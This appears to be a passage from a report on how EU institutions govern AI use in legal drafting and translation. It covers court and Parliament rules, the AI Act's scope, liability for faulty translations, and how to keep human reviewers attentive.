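The Court of Justice of the European Union has the most explicit rules. Its 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* requires continuous human supervision of AI tools and keeps cloud services out of judicial work to protect confidential files. The Court also expects staff to keep the skills they need to take over if a system fails. A board of judges and administrators then oversaw the choice of tools and prepared a set of ethical rules, according to the Court's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

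The Court of Justice of the European Union adopted its *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Charter* in January 2026. The charter requires users to check the accuracy and completeness of AI output "in each case" and to label any unchecked output they pass on to anyone else. Responsibility for the final document rests with an individual and "cannot be transferred to the AI system".

Other institutions have looser or narrower rules. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on public generative AI tools, staff were never to copy the output directly into public documents, especially legally binding ones. The guidelines didn't cover the Commission's own translation system. The Parliament's staff have had to label AI-assisted work since 2024, but its elected members don't have to disclose using AI to help write an amendment. Its secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, has promised new guidelines based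 on openness, confidentiality and checking. Stanciuc notes that the Parliament may have to change its rules of procedure to make the new guidelines binding on members.

On 12 November 2026 the Parliament also adopted a resolution on AI by 405 votes to 133. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) reports that members accepted AI as a support for lawmaking but not as a replacement for human political responsibility. Such a resolution expresses a position and doesn't bind translators or drafters.

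The EU's AI Act adds little here. It puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those for uses listed in its third annex. The annex covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, but it doesn't mention drafting or translating legislation. For the listed uses, the duties now start in December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the June vote to simplify the law, presents the changes as keeping the law's main provisions and risk-based approach.

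Even in court, most translation probably falls outside the high-risk category. The Act exempts systems that only prepare material for a later assessment, and its preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example. A tool that compared language versions and suggested to a judge what a provision meant would be more likely to count as high-risk, so software that helps a court find a mistranslation could face stricter rules than the software that produced it.

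Rules about which official is responsible for a text don't compensate an importer who follows a faulty one, either. To recover losses from the EU, the importer would have to prove actual damage, a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, and a direct link between the two. Suing the software company would also be difficult because the importer has no contract with it. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from December 2026, cover software but not purely financial losses such as an unexpected customs bill.

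It would be more consistent for the institution that publishes a text to bear the cost of hidden errors in it, whether a person or a machine made them. The institution chooses the tools and decides how much checking to pay for. If readers bear the cost instead, the institution can save money by checking less.

### Assistance or automation

Biel distinguishes augmentation, in which AI supports a translator who keeps control of the decisions, from automation, in which software replaces the translator. Biel favours augmentation for legal texts because a small change can alter people's rights and because somebody has to take responsibility. *Competence Framework 2026* (Kocijančič Pokorn, Salmi and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view. It sets out what European translation degrees should teach, including how to edit and evaluate machine output using professional judgement. Both works come from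 people who train translators and so have a stake in the answer.

Biel's legal examples show why accountability matters. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a police officer used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search a car. The Spanish question was closer to "Can I find the car?" The court excluded the evidence because the driver hadn't clearly consented. That version of the software is long out of date, but the same problem arises when nobody in a conversation can vouch for the translation.

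The case for automation is strongest where there is too much text for people to translate. Suppose a translator can produce 8 pages of legislation a day and a reviewer can check 30, each working 220 days a year. Albania's 100,000 pages would take one person about 57 years to translate from scratch, or about 15 years to review. Publishing machine translations without review would take almost no human time. These rates are assumptions, but they illustrate why a small country would want to automate, and why even a quick human check would still take years of staff time.

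Supporters of automation can also point out that people make serious mistakes. Human translators worked on the Romanian state aid rule and the many faulty versions of the GDPR. In the Hong Kong study, translators rated an AI system's work as more accurate than the official translation. Biel doesn't compare how often people, AI systems, and people working with AI systems change an obligation, so the argument for human control rests more on responsibility than on proven accuracy.

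A human check does little good if the checker accepts a translation because it reads well. Biel cites a survey of Polish legal practitioners who highly trusted general translation software and showed little awareness of its risks. In surveys from Greece and Canada, lawyers regularly used free translation tools and were satisfied with them, yet a substantial share edited the output little or not at all. Those surveys relied on self-reports and did not measure how many errors the lawyers missed, and lawyers are not trained translators. The findings are still a warning for institutions that plan to give the final check to any lawyer who speaks the language.

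Checking can also take far longer than writing. Chiocchetti described a member of the Parliament who had received wrong legal advice from an AI tool. The Parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove it wrong. An institution that speeds up drafting without hiring more reviewers will end up with either a backlog or superficial checks.

Clément-Wilz and colleagues suggest grading documents by how much AI each kind should involve. A press release could then get a lighter check than a regulation. Grading the parts of a single law is harder. Courts use the preamble to work out the purpose of the rules, so it may not be safe to automate even though it usually creates no obligations. One wrong digit in a routine-looking annex of product codes can change the customs duty on a shipment.

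For provisions that create duties, reviewers should do more than approve a finished translation. They could first note from the source who must do what and by when, before reading the AI version. This takes longer, but they form their own view before fluent wording can influence it. Institutions could also measure how attentive reviewers are by planting a few known errors in the translations they review and removing them before publication. Airports similarly add images of fake weapons to baggage screeners' X-rays. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, their signatures still show who is responsible for the text, but they don't show that anyone has checked it.
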